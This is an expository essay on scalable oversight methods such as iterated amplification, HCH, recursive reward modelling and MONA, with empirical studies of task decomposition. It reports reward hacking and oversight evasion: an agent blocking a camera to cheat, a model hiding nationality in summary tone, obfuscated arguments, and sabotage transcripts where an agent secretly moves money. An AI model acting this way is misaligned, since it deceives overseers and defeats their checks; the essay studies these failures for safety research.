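Christiano and colleagues sketched how a person might compare two transit designs with help from $X$. The person could begin by asking which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. To judge usefulness, they might ask $X$ to forecast how many people will use the system, and $X$ could start from current usage, correct for measurement errors and extrapolate the trend. To estimate construction costs, they might ask what similar projects cost and how this one differs.

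Some of the questions require the person to make value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable, how to weigh different benefits, and how much costs in the distant future should count. Suppose one design costs \$1 billion to build and \$20 million a year to maintain, and the other costs \$800 million and \$35 million a year. Over 30 years, the first is cheaper if future costs count in full (\$1.6 billion against \$1.85 billion). If the city discounts future costs by 8% a year, the second is slightly cheaper (\$1.19 billion against \$1.23 billion). Two planners who agree on all the facts can therefore choose different designs because they discount future costs differently.

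The argument that this procedure lets a system learn an objective nobody can write down has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can write a formula for a good transit system, and nobody can take in enough of two designs to score them reliably. (Empirical)
2. A person can split the comparison into questions that $X$ can answer, or that the person can split further. (Empirical)
3. After seeing the answers, the person can compare the designs better than $X$ could alone. (Empirical)
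4. In choosing the questions and weighing the answers, the person applies their own values. (True of any comparison that involves trade-offs)
5. The procedure therefore produces an answer that reflects the person's values and that $X$ can learn from, although nobody has written a reward function. (Conclusion)

If the conclusion is only that a target exists, it is modest, because a careless planner's judgements would also provide one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mentions later formal work that describes a task as a computation that occasionally takes a person's judgement as input, and defines correctness by those judgements. This makes the target precise even if the judgements are unwise. To be useful, the target must also be one the person would endorse on reflection, which depends largely on premises 2 and 3.

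Christiano and colleagues point out that the help in premise 3 doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of $X$ working together do only 10% better than one copy, $X$ can still learn from the result. Companies and other organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of $X$ should be easier to coordinate than employees. They can work one after another on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, and they avoid office politics because they train only to answer the question in front of them. This is a reasonable case for some improvement, but it doesn't show that the improvements would continue for many rounds.

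Premise 2 is more doubtful. In OpenAI's account, it requires that people can identify clear smaller components of a task and can do very small instances themselves. For instance, someone protecting a computer network could ask separately about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. In the smallest tasks, a person would judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. People don't need to read all the material to split a task. They could keep splitting a question about a hundred-page design document they hadn't read until each part depended on a few isolated facts.

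But some tasks may not split neatly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says it is still an open question which tasks people can usefully split, and warns that the parts can lose context or be poorly specified. Experiments with people are the obvious way to test whether tasks can be split usefully.

If premises 2 and 3 hold, amplification has an advantage over writing a reward first and training a capable system to maximise it. $X$ learns how the person weighs costs and risks while it learns to estimate them. Developers who could measure the quality of a transit design independently wouldn't need this, because they could let an AI search for whatever prediction method worked best.

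### A person consulting copies of themselves

If $X$ learned perfectly from every round, it would come to answer as a large team of people would. Start with a system $X_0$ that never answers, and let

$$X_{n+1}=\text{Amplify}^{H}(X_n)$$

Then $X_1$ gives the answers of a person working alone. $X_2$ gives the answers of a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom works alone. If everyone asks ten questions, five levels contain 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 people. Christiano calls the limit HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". It satisfies

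$$\text{HCH}=\text{Amplify}^{H}(\text{HCH})$$

Nobody could build this endless tree, but it gives a precise meaning to the idea of what a person would conclude with unlimited help.

A commenter on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) objected that many systems, some of them weird, might satisfy such a definition. For example, if everyone passed the question on and repeated the reply, any reply would fit the equation. Building the tree up from $X_0$ removes this ambiguity, because the same people would then return no answer at any level. *Capability amplification* defines the limit this way and holds that the sequence converges under some simple technical assumptions.

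For amplification to match any other AI system, the tree must be able to solve any problem that a more capable mind could. The hope is that a person above some threshold of general ability could solve any such problem, given enough time, memory and equally able helpers, and that some people are above that threshold. Computers have a similar threshold, since a machine that can follow a few basic kinds of instruction can run any program, given enough time and memory.

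Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* gives some theoretical support by proving that an idealised version of amplification can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in an exponential number of steps. Roughly, this is possible because a very long calculation can be written on a strip of numbered cells. To find the contents of one cell after step 1,000, a person only needs to ask what was in that cell and its neighbours after step 999. Copies of that person answer by asking the same kind of question about the step before, so nobody has to follow the whole calculation. But the proof assumes that people calculate reliably and that training is perfect, so it doesn't show that real people could divide up a difficult judgement in the same way.

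A tree that can run any program may also fail to understand what the program has discovered. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* therefore asks for more than computing power. The tree should be better informed than any computation somewhat simpler than itself. Let $\mathbb{E}^1$ stand for the tree's estimates, $\mathbb{E}^2$ for the other computation's estimates and $\mathbb{E}$ for an observer's. The tree *dominates* the other computation, from the observer's point of view, if for every bounded quantity $Z$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of estimates,

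$$\mathbb{E}\left[Z\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}^1[Z]\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\right]$$

Suppose a program puts the risk that a new metro line will flood at 20%, while the tree puts it at 70%. An observer who hears both figures should settle on 70%. This standard is demanding because the program may have found an effective rule that nobody had thought of. If the program has learned from past cases that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies, the tree must be able to check that rule against the same cases and use it too. Christiano thinks practical versions of amplification probably can't meet this standard without additional mechanisms.

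*Capability amplification* gives a hard case for the threshold assumption. Each person in the tree works for one day and has never encountered calculus, and together they must write a very good textbook on general relativity. One day may be too short for anyone to learn the theory, however the others present it. The group would then have to explain the theory correctly with the understanding spread across many people, none of whom understood it individually. Christiano thought this sounded hard and that the usual ways of organising collaboration mostly don't address it.

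Some skills can't be split because people don't know how they perform them. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* discusses an example from Wei Dai, in which someone has learned to translate French by seeing many phrases and their translations. They may be able to translate a sentence only by looking at all of it, without being aware of the steps in between. Christiano proposes splitting such tasks anyway and accepting worse results. After enough rounds, the system might be unable to translate any French and could only recommend a dictionary.

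Christiano accepts this loss because he also wants to keep each person's questions simple. He expects that arbitrarily complex material could make a person behave badly, for instance if it contained a clever argument for sabotaging the team. An overseer who answered only the billion most common questions would be easier to protect, but might no longer be above the threshold. He hopes that a large enough team of such overseers could still learn to draw on outside knowledge, including human experts, to replace the skills it had lost, but whether it could is an open question.

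People may also need much longer than a day to work out what they care about, and a tree of people who each have one day may never find out. Christiano doesn't consider this an important obstacle, because a system with only a basic understanding of human values could remain under human control and learn more later. Until then, it would have to be especially cautious or risk doing things that people consider terrible.

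## Where the four approaches coincide and where they differ

Imitation, RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning are ways for a model to learn from an *overseer*, whoever supplies its training signal. Amplification is a choice of overseer, namely a person working with copies of the model. A developer who uses amplification still has to decide whether the model should learn by copying this overseer's answers, optimizing for the overseer's ratings or inferring the overseer's goals.

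Without copies of the model to answer subquestions, amplification reduces to an older method. If the number of subquestions $k$ in Christiano and colleagues' algorithm is 0, the person answers alone, so $\text{Amplify}^H(X)=H$, and training $X$ on those answers is behavioural cloning. If the person, still without copies, compares the model's answers instead of writing their own, the method is RLHF. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) calls the two versions with copies *imitative* and *approval-based* amplification.

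| How the model learns | From a person alone | From a person with copies of the model |
|---|---|---|
| It copies the overseer's answers | Behavioural cloning | Imitative amplification |
| It seeks high ratings from the overseer | RLHF | Approval-based amplification |

### One question, three answers

Suppose a city wants to know where to build a tram line, and the model is choosing between a river route, a hospital route and a university route. A planner works on the question with copies of the model and answers "the hospital route". The planner didn't think of the university route, but would rate it higher if they saw it.

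Write $A^*$ for the planner's answer and $S(A)$ for the score the planner would give to answer $A$. Imitation changes the model's parameters in the direction that most increases the log-probability of $A^*$. *REINFORCE*, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, has the model sample an answer, then raises that answer's log-probability in proportion to its score:

$$\text{Imitation: }\nabla\log X(A^*\mid Q)\qquad\quad \text{REINFORCE: }S(A)\,\nabla\log X(A\mid Q),\;\; A\sim X$$

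In the simplest possible model, each answer has one adjustable number, and its probability $p(A)$ is proportional to $e$ raised to that number. An imitation step then adds $1-p(A)$ to the number for the planner's answer and subtracts $p(A)$ from each of the others. A REINFORCE step adds, on average,

$$p(A)\left(S(A)-\bar{S}\right)$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the model's average score, 0.46 in this example. The table shows one step of each kind.

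| Route | Starting probability | Planner's score | After imitation | After an average REINFORCE step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 0.2 | 28% | 45% |
| Hospital | 30% | 0.6 | 56% | 32% |
| University | 20% | 0.9 | 15% | 23% |

Imitation moves the model quickly towards the hospital route and makes the university route less likely. REINFORCE moves the model more slowly and makes both routes that score above average more likely. After enough steps, the imitator always answers "hospital" and the reinforcement learner always answers "university".

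A single REINFORCE step can make a worse answer more likely. If the model samples the river route, the step makes that route more likely because its score of 0.2 is positive. Training still works because better answers get larger increases. Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average score, so that sampling a below-average answer makes it less likely.

### The overseer's answer and the overseer's favourite

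William Saunders (posting as William_S, 2019) argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that imitation and reinforcement learning would reach the same answer with unlimited computation. In his imitation version, the model samples many answers, the amplified overseer scores each one, and the model learns to give the highest-scoring one.

Wei Dai objected that an imitator should give the answer the overseer would give. If the overseer searches only a few options, perhaps for safety, the model should reproduce that limited search. Rohin Shah agreed and said that both proposed versions sounded like reinforcement learning. To imitate the overseer, a developer would collect the overseer's answers to many questions and train the model on those. For the tram line, Shah's procedure leads to the hospital route, while the one he criticised leads to the university route.

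William_S replied that the overseer can score every possible answer before choosing one. A planner who did this would answer "university", and the two methods would agree. But scoring every answer is practical only when there are few of them. There are about $10^{143}$ strings of 100 letters and spaces, so for most questions an overseer's own answer will differ from the one they would rate highest.

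The difference matters most when the overseer scores answers incorrectly. Dai pointed out that if a bad answer gets a high score, training will probably sample it eventually and then make it more common. An imitator learns that answer only if the overseer gives it. William_S thought imitation had the same problem, which is true if the overseer searches widely enough to find the bad answer too.

Christiano said that he usually has reinforcement learning in mind for training the model on the amplified overseer's judgements. Shah had wondered why this was needed when each answer gets only one reward. Christiano explained that the model still writes its answer one word at a time. Shah then described each word as an action that gets no reward, except the last, which gets the overseer's score for the whole answer.

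William_S expected imitation to learn faster than reinforcement learning if human examples have already brought the model close to good answers, because imitation doesn't have to find them by trial and error. Reinforcement learning could be faster if the examples are poor or hard to reproduce exactly, as they were for Christiano's block-stacking robot.

It is less obvious that approval-based amplification keeps improving the overseer. A model that gets better at choosing moves in a video game doesn't necessarily get better at judging them, so it may be no more help to the person who scores the next round. William_S's solution relies on the fact that judging a move involves subquestions, such as what would be most useful to know about its consequences. The model can learn to answer these better too, which improves the person's judgements.

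### Turning one method into another

Imitation is a special case of reinforcement learning in which the overseer's answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0. With these rewards, the average REINFORCE step in the tram example points in the same direction as the imitation step but is 0.3 times as long, because the model gives the rewarded answer 30% of the time. If the model gave that answer once in a million attempts, it would need about a million attempts to earn its first reward, whereas an imitator learns from the first demonstration.

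The equivalence does not hold if the overseer's answers vary. Suppose the planner says "hospital" 60% of the time and "university" 40% of the time. A model trained by behavioural cloning learns to give the two answers in those proportions, but a model that earns a point for matching the planner does best by always saying "hospital".

Approval can also become a form of imitation. Hubinger notes that the overseer could score each answer by how close it is to what they would have said before seeing it. Approval-based amplification would then have the same theoretical limit as imitative amplification, which is Christiano's endless tree of people consulting one another (HCH).

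Inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce an imitator. For example, suppose a commuter catches the bus on 90% of days and walks on the rest. If a system infers the commuter's reward by assuming the commuter is noisily rational, then acts with the same amount of noise, it also catches the bus on 90% of days. If it instead maximises the inferred reward, it catches the bus every day, which improves on the commuter only if the walks were mistakes.

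Christiano said in the 2019 exchange that this combination is the kind of algorithm he normally means by imitation learning. Shah said the hope is that a system may need fewer examples if it looks for the goal that explains them. But looking for the goal brings back the problem of telling goals from mistakes.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero combines imitation with a goal that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search program runs the network many times to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network is then trained to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, which makes the next search stronger. Researchers call this pattern *expert iteration*, and some current language models are trained on their own checked answers in a similar loop.

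Expert iteration is amplification with an *external objective*, a measure of success independent of the overseer. The search corresponds to the person working with copies, and training the network to the distillation step. If the search overrates a move, the program will tend to lose games after playing it, and the network can learn from the losses, a correction that amplification lacks. William_S's version of imitation is also close to expert iteration, but it uses the overseer's score instead of victory at Go.

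### Approval-directed agents

Most tasks involve many actions, and an overseer can rate each one or wait and rate the outcome. In Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, an AI system called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

A chess program normally plays the moves most likely to win, but Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good. So the quality of Arthur's decisions can't exceed the ability of either of them. Christiano thinks this is less restrictive than it sounds, because Hugh can be much more capable as a judge than he would be in Arthur's place. Arthur predicts most of the ratings instead of getting them from Hugh, so Hugh can in principle spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a moment. Hugh can also judge very small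 decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. And he can use AI assistants, including Arthur, which makes him an amplified overseer.

Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for an unnecessary detour, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, so Arthur takes the detour.

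Christiano's main safety argument for approval-directed agents is that small mistakes do less harm. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, will do a superficial job, and Hugh will probably notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from him.

This seems right for carelessness, but less so for errors that a clever system can exploit. Arthur may find a harmful action that Hugh rates highly because Hugh doesn't understand it. Christiano's answer is to have Arthur also base his internal decisions on what Hugh would approve of. Hugh wouldn't approve of Arthur looking for flaws in his ratings, so Arthur wouldn't look for them. Christiano thought the most important open question about the idea was probably whether anyone can build an intelligent system that works this way throughout.

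### Recursive reward modelling

Rating every action requires Hugh to know which early steps will prove useful. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, prefer to have people judge outcomes. A person can recognise that a project went well without knowing which early decisions made it succeed. Reinforcement learning then identifies which actions led to a good outcome, a task known as *credit assignment*.

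For outcomes that people can't judge alone, they propose recursive reward modelling, the approach behind Leike's later experiments with AI critics:

1. A person trains an agent $A_1$ by judging its results without help, as in RLHF.
2. With help from $A_1$, the person judges the results of a second agent, $A_2$, on a harder task.
3. $A_2$ then helps the person train $A_3$, and so on.

For example, a person would need days to read and assess each fantasy novel an agent wrote. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the person can train the assistants by judging their work. Leike and colleagues describe the method as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation.

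The method assumes that solutions are easier to check than to find, which is true of many mathematical problems. To check a proposed round trip through 20 cities, a person only has to confirm that it visits each city once and that 20 roads exist, but there are about $6\times10^{16}$ possible round trips. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be as hard as finding it. They suggest asking for an explanation as well, since explanations are usually easier to check than to produce.

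They use logic to describe what each added assistant could contribute. Without help, a person can train an agent to find a plan $x$ that passes a test $\varphi$. With an assistant that looks for the most serious objection $y$, the person can train for a plan that survives every objection:

$$\exists x\;\varphi(x)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \exists x\;\forall y\;\varphi(x,y)$$

Adding more assistants adds more layers, which suggests that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. But the analogy assumes that each assistant finds the best objection and that the person applies the test correctly.

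The person must also split the evaluation into parts that cover everything important. If nobody checks whether a novel's ending makes sense, the agent isn't rewarded for writing one that does. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes by early agents would lead to larger ones later.

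### MONA

Judging an agent by outcomes gives it an incentive to set up later rewards in ways the overseer doesn't understand. MONA removes this incentive by replacing later rewards with the overseer's forecast of how well each action will turn out. Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as formalising an aim similar to that of approval-directed agents.

The researchers tested it in a game on a 4×4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. It is meant to push in only one box, and the camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first as well. To produce the overseer's forecasts, the researchers calculated how useful each step would be to an agent that played as intended.

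Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final results from the original data:

| Result | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated by blocking the camera | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Played as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started with an agent that always cheated, and MONA trained it to play as intended. However, the forecasts used in training came from an exact solution to the game, which no overseer of a difficult task would have. Heath tried forecasts from simple learned models instead. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so this run is weak evidence that MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer.

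A journey with two stages shows how MONA compares with imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning. An expert usually takes the bus and then walks.

| Journey | Time |
|---|---|
| Bus, then walk (the expert's choice) | 40 minutes |
| Train, then walk | 30 minutes |
| Tram, then walk | 45 minutes |
| Tram, then bicycle | 20 minutes |

Suppose walking is the only option after the bus or the train, and the expert would also walk after the tram. An imitator takes the bus, like the expert. MONA chooses the train if the overseer forecasts the journey time assuming that the expert chooses the second stage. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the tram and bicycle, which save time only when used together.

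Farquhar and colleagues proved that with this kind of forecast, MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert. But it can miss plans like the bicycle plan, because it rejects a first step whose benefit depends on a later action that the overseer doesn't expect. It rejects blocking the camera in the grid game for the same reason, since that helps only if the agent later pushes in both boxes.

The protection disappears if approval depends on actual outcomes. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them using only the summaries. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hid nationality in the tone of the summary, but MONA prevented this. The researchers then had a separate, unchanging model make a decision from each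 summary and used the result as the approval score. The hidden signals returned, because a summary with the right tone led that model to the rewarded decision.

An overseer can also misjudge where a step will lead. Filan, in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, raises an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo about an AI that writes a book. An overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines a finished book that will sell well, and approves, but may not realise that the book is propaganda for AI. Rewarding one step at a time doesn't prevent this, because the overseer's forecast is already wrong when they approve the step.

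Lindner, one of MONA's developers, also told Filan that the result of the experiment with programming tests probably depended on how the grader scored them. He had instructed it to reward correct tests, but it seems to have also scored thorough ones slightly higher. If easy and thorough tests had scored the same, MONA would not have discouraged the model from writing easy ones. An overseer must therefore rate the first step of a scheme at least slightly below honest work, but doesn't have to recognise the scheme.

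MONA doesn't specify who the overseer is, so a developer could combine it with amplification by having copies of the system help the overseer forecast the results of its actions. Better forecasts would let the system follow more ambitious plans, but the overseer would then depend on the copies' honesty as well as their ability.

### Hubinger's comparison

Hubinger compared three ways of training on an amplified overseer, using four criteria. *Outer alignment* means that a system that perfectly achieved its training objective would be one that people want. *Inner alignment* means that training produces a system with that objective. The other two criteria are whether developers could afford the training and whether the result would be capable enough. In the versions he compared, the model is also trained to reduce the overseer's estimate of the chance that the model will do something catastrophic.

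| Criterion | Imitative | Approval-based | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Depends on the people in HCH, whose behaviour developers can influence | Hard to guarantee, because models may exploit the ratings | Very uncertain, because the limit is hard to analyse |
| Inner alignment | Depends on preventing deception; rewarding single answers may help | The same, but models gain by fooling the person | Possibly harder, if models plan over many steps |
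| Cost of training | Probably competitive for reasoning, but not for fine movement | Possibly cheaper, if judging is easier than answering | Needs only feedback and can handle long tasks |
| Capability | Limited to what HCH can do | May include ideas no person would have, or convincing bad ones | May also include long-term strategies |

Hubinger doesn't pick an overall winner. Imitative amplification has the clearest safety case because its limit contains only people. The other two could be more capable because they can use ideas that people would recognise but never produce, but this also makes their behaviour harder to predict. These arguments assume idealised training, and a real model might be far from any of the limits.

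### The four approaches side by side

The table describes each approach in its basic form. Amplification can also fail in the ways typical of whichever method the model uses to learn from the overseer.

| | Imitation | RLHF | Inverse reinforcement learning | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | A person's actions | A person's judgements of outputs | A reward inferred from a person's behaviour | Answers or judgements from a person working with copies of the model |
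| **What the person must be able to do** | Perform the task in a way the model can copy | Recognise better work | Act in ways that reveal their goals | Split the task and combine the answers |
| **Assumption about human error** | The demonstrations are good enough to copy, mistakes included | Errors are mostly random | A known model describes the errors | People make few serious errors when they have help |
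| **Ceiling** | Roughly the demonstrator's ability, though faster and with fewer lapses | The best work that people can recognise | The system's own ability to pursue the inferred goal | What a person could work out with unlimited help |
| **Typical failure** | Small errors compound, or the model copies only the failures | Outputs look better than they are | The system competently pursues the wrong goal | The model learns mistakes in splitting or combining as if they were correct |

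## Whether people can split real tasks into parts they can judge

Iterated amplification needs people to split hard tasks well enough that the combined answers are at least slightly better than the model's own. Critics argue that some problems require an understanding of the whole that none of the parts contains. Splitting such a problem would give the model no better answers to learn from.

### Wentworth's objection

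John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that many tasks can be split well. On a car production line, each worker can do one job without understanding the whole car. In a competitive market, a bicycle maker can buy tyres without knowing how to make rubber. But Wentworth doubts that people can find good ways to divide problems in general. An overseer who relies on splitting must also split the subproblems and their parts, and a single one that can't be divided well can ruin the final answer.

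Suppose a planner asks copies of a model about the cost, passenger numbers and flood risk of two metro lines. Every answer could be correct, yet the city might do better to allow more homes near its offices so that fewer people had to travel. No question about metro lines leads to that idea. The planner would have to think about why people travel at all, and someone who already understood that would have less need to split the task.

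Amplification needs a group to succeed when each member does only a small part of the task. The fact that large groups can do anything one person can is weak evidence that this is possible, because a group of 100 can let its best member do all the thinking.

Wentworth's main evidence comes from existing organisations. He has worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared the same aims but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Copies of one person would also share the same aims, but each would still have to find out what the others knew and which of it mattered.

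He also expects a large tree of people to favour persuasive answers over correct ones. Someone far down the tree might abandon their question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is compelling, the person above passes it on. If one reply in every 1,000 were like this, a tree of 11,111 people would produce about 11 of them, and the most persuasive would be passed furthest up the tree. This could happen even if everyone in the tree were honest.

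Wei Dai thinks Wentworth leans too heavily on the comparison with organisations. Economists usually attribute firms' inefficiency to people's differing interests, which can lead an employee to exaggerate their contribution. Copies of one person would have less reason to do this, and their labour would be so cheap that they could use far more of it for coordination than any company can. Wentworth answers that a shared goal doesn't supply missing information. A firm learns from prices which materials are scarce, and would need to know this even if all its suppliers wanted the same thing. People also reflexively play down evidence against their own answers, and copies would probably do so too. Dai is also sceptical of such trees, but doesn't think experience with companies settles the matter.

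Other defenders argue that understanding a problem already involves splitting it, since someone who spends years on a problem also works on one small question at a time. Unlike a tree of people, that person remembers their earlier answers and can notice connections between them. If this is right, the dispute is about whether people can pass on enough of what they have understood through short written answers.

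A trained model can carry some of that understanding from one question to the next. Current language models have learned from textbooks on most subjects, so a person working with one doesn't have to rebuild calculus from nothing, as people would in Christiano's example of the relativity textbook. The objection is therefore weaker against this setup than against a tree of people who each have one day. But the model learned by imitating existing text, so its knowledge isn't evidence that splitting tasks adds anything.

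### Books and film reviews

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI split up the task of summarising a novel, which takes people a long time to judge. They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections, then to summarise the summaries until only one remained. People could supervise each step without having read the book, since they only had to compare a summary with the text it condensed. The final summaries matched human-written ones for about 5% of books. Many of the others left out important details or missed the broader context.

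This was real progress on supervision, but the task was easy to split because a program can cut a novel into sections without understanding it. Dividing the design of a transit system into parts requires understanding the problem.

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only part of it. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a colleague added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step seemed likely enough.

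Judges who saw the main claim with no support did no better than chance. When the arguments had two levels of support, averaging about four steps, the most accurate scoring rule accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. However, Ought chose that rule after seeing the results, and two other rules gave 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and the data didn't establish that two levels worked better than one.

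One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the supporting claims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. The judges found this convincing, but the reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert who wrote the rebuttals could not point this out, because no quotation from the review stated it.

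Splitting also hid the evidence for some true claims. A reviewer can convey that a film is good by describing its scenes for a whole paragraph, without praising it in any sentence. Judges who saw only short extracts missed the overall effect. This is a small version of Wentworth's problem, in texts that fit on one page. Ought expected larger trees and written rebuttals to help, but hadn't yet tried them.

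Language models show a similar loss when they split questions themselves. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each subquestion in a separate context, where it couldn't see the original question. Its written reasoning matched how it reached its answers better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did, which made the work easier to check. But the model kept only some of the accuracy that step-by-step reasoning adds.

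### When every part looks right

A long argument can be wrong even though nobody can find a faulty step. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020 while studying debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

Suppose an AI system defends a metro design with an argument in 1,000 steps. If $\delta_i$ is the chance that step $i$ is wrong, then

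$$P(\text{at least one step is wrong})\le\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\delta_i$$

If each of the 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, those chances add up to 1, so the formula gives no guarantee that the conclusion is right. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole argument is sound is only about 37%. But anyone who looks at a single step will correctly judge it 99.9% likely to be right, so a rule like Ought's, which rejects an argument only when some step looks weak, would accept this one. To use the formula to be 95% sure of the conclusion, the planner would need to know that each step had at most a 0.005% chance of being wrong, and people's judgements are far less precise than that.

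More checking may not help. If exactly one of 1,000 steps is wrong and a person can examine only 50, they have a 5% chance of finding the mistake. An honest AI assistant may not know where it is either, because finding it can be as hard as solving the original problem. The planner could refuse to trust any long argument, but would then also reject sound ones, which look the same as flawed ones.

In Christiano and colleagues' algorithm, the person chooses the subquestions and the copies gain nothing by winning an argument, so there is less reason to construct such a split deliberately. The danger grows if the model proposes the split, or if training rewards the model for answers the person finds convincing. In the 2026 experiments, models did most of the splitting.

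### Splits that lose the question

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called *subtask delegation*. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could change its other answers. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. The researchers used this method on questions where the model had been least sure of its answer. The table gives the number of correct answers, with the people's answers decided by majority vote.

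| Task | Questions | People alone | Model alone | With delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up chains of facts | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Reading long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| **All** | **122** | **43** | **46** | **36** |

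Delegation worked best on questions that required several separate facts, which people could look up on the web and the model could combine. On the long stories, delegation beat people working alone, but people took almost no part in it. The model answered 99.5% of the reading subtasks with high confidence, and the final score equalled the model's own score.

The science questions went badly because they required people to consider several constraints at once, such as a molecule's symmetry and the steps needed to make it. Sometimes the model answered every subtask confidently and still reached the wrong conclusion. The comparison with people alone is a little unfair because the correct option always came first on these questions, and people chose the first option 38% of the time, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice questions.

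In some logic puzzles, the model translated each character's statement into formal logic but left out the step that determined the answer, which was to work out which statements could be true together. This supports Wentworth, since the split covered everything except the hard part.

The deception items were about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model split this item into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all 14 itself, and none of them was about whether the agent was doing anything wrong.

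A score of 0 out of 17 is worse than guessing. About a third of the conversations in the full collection were honest, so a system that always answered "not suspicious" should have got some right. The combined answers may not have addressed the question. Excluding these 17 items, delegation gave 36 correct answers out of 105, compared with 34 for people alone and 32 for the model. These differences could easily be due to chance.

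This failure looks easier to fix than the one on science questions. The person or model splitting the task has to keep its purpose in mind, and a better instruction might be enough to ensure that. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, published in October 2026, tried such an instruction.

### Fewer corrections of the model's mistakes

In the follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the model first stated the overall objective and then explained how each subtask served it. It could split unresolved subtasks again. The person reviewed the final answer. The study had 416 participants and covered 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

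The fix seems to have worked. Both studies used transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a collection of attempted sabotage by AI agents. On these transcripts, committees with delegation were right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 61% for people without help. The assisting model, Gemini 3 Flash, also scored 71.7% by itself.

Across all the questions, delegation raised committee accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions that Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On those it got right, accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points. If $p$ is the share of questions that Gemini answered correctly, about 63.4%, these changes combine as

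$$p\times 11.5-(1-p)\times 14.4\approx 7.3-5.3=2.0$$

The committees gained more from agreeing with Gemini when it was right than they lost by agreeing when it was wrong. They corrected Gemini's mistakes on about 13% of all questions without delegation and about 8% with it. On detailed plans for a household robot, delegation reduced the share of unsafe plans that people caught from 89.7% to 84.9%.

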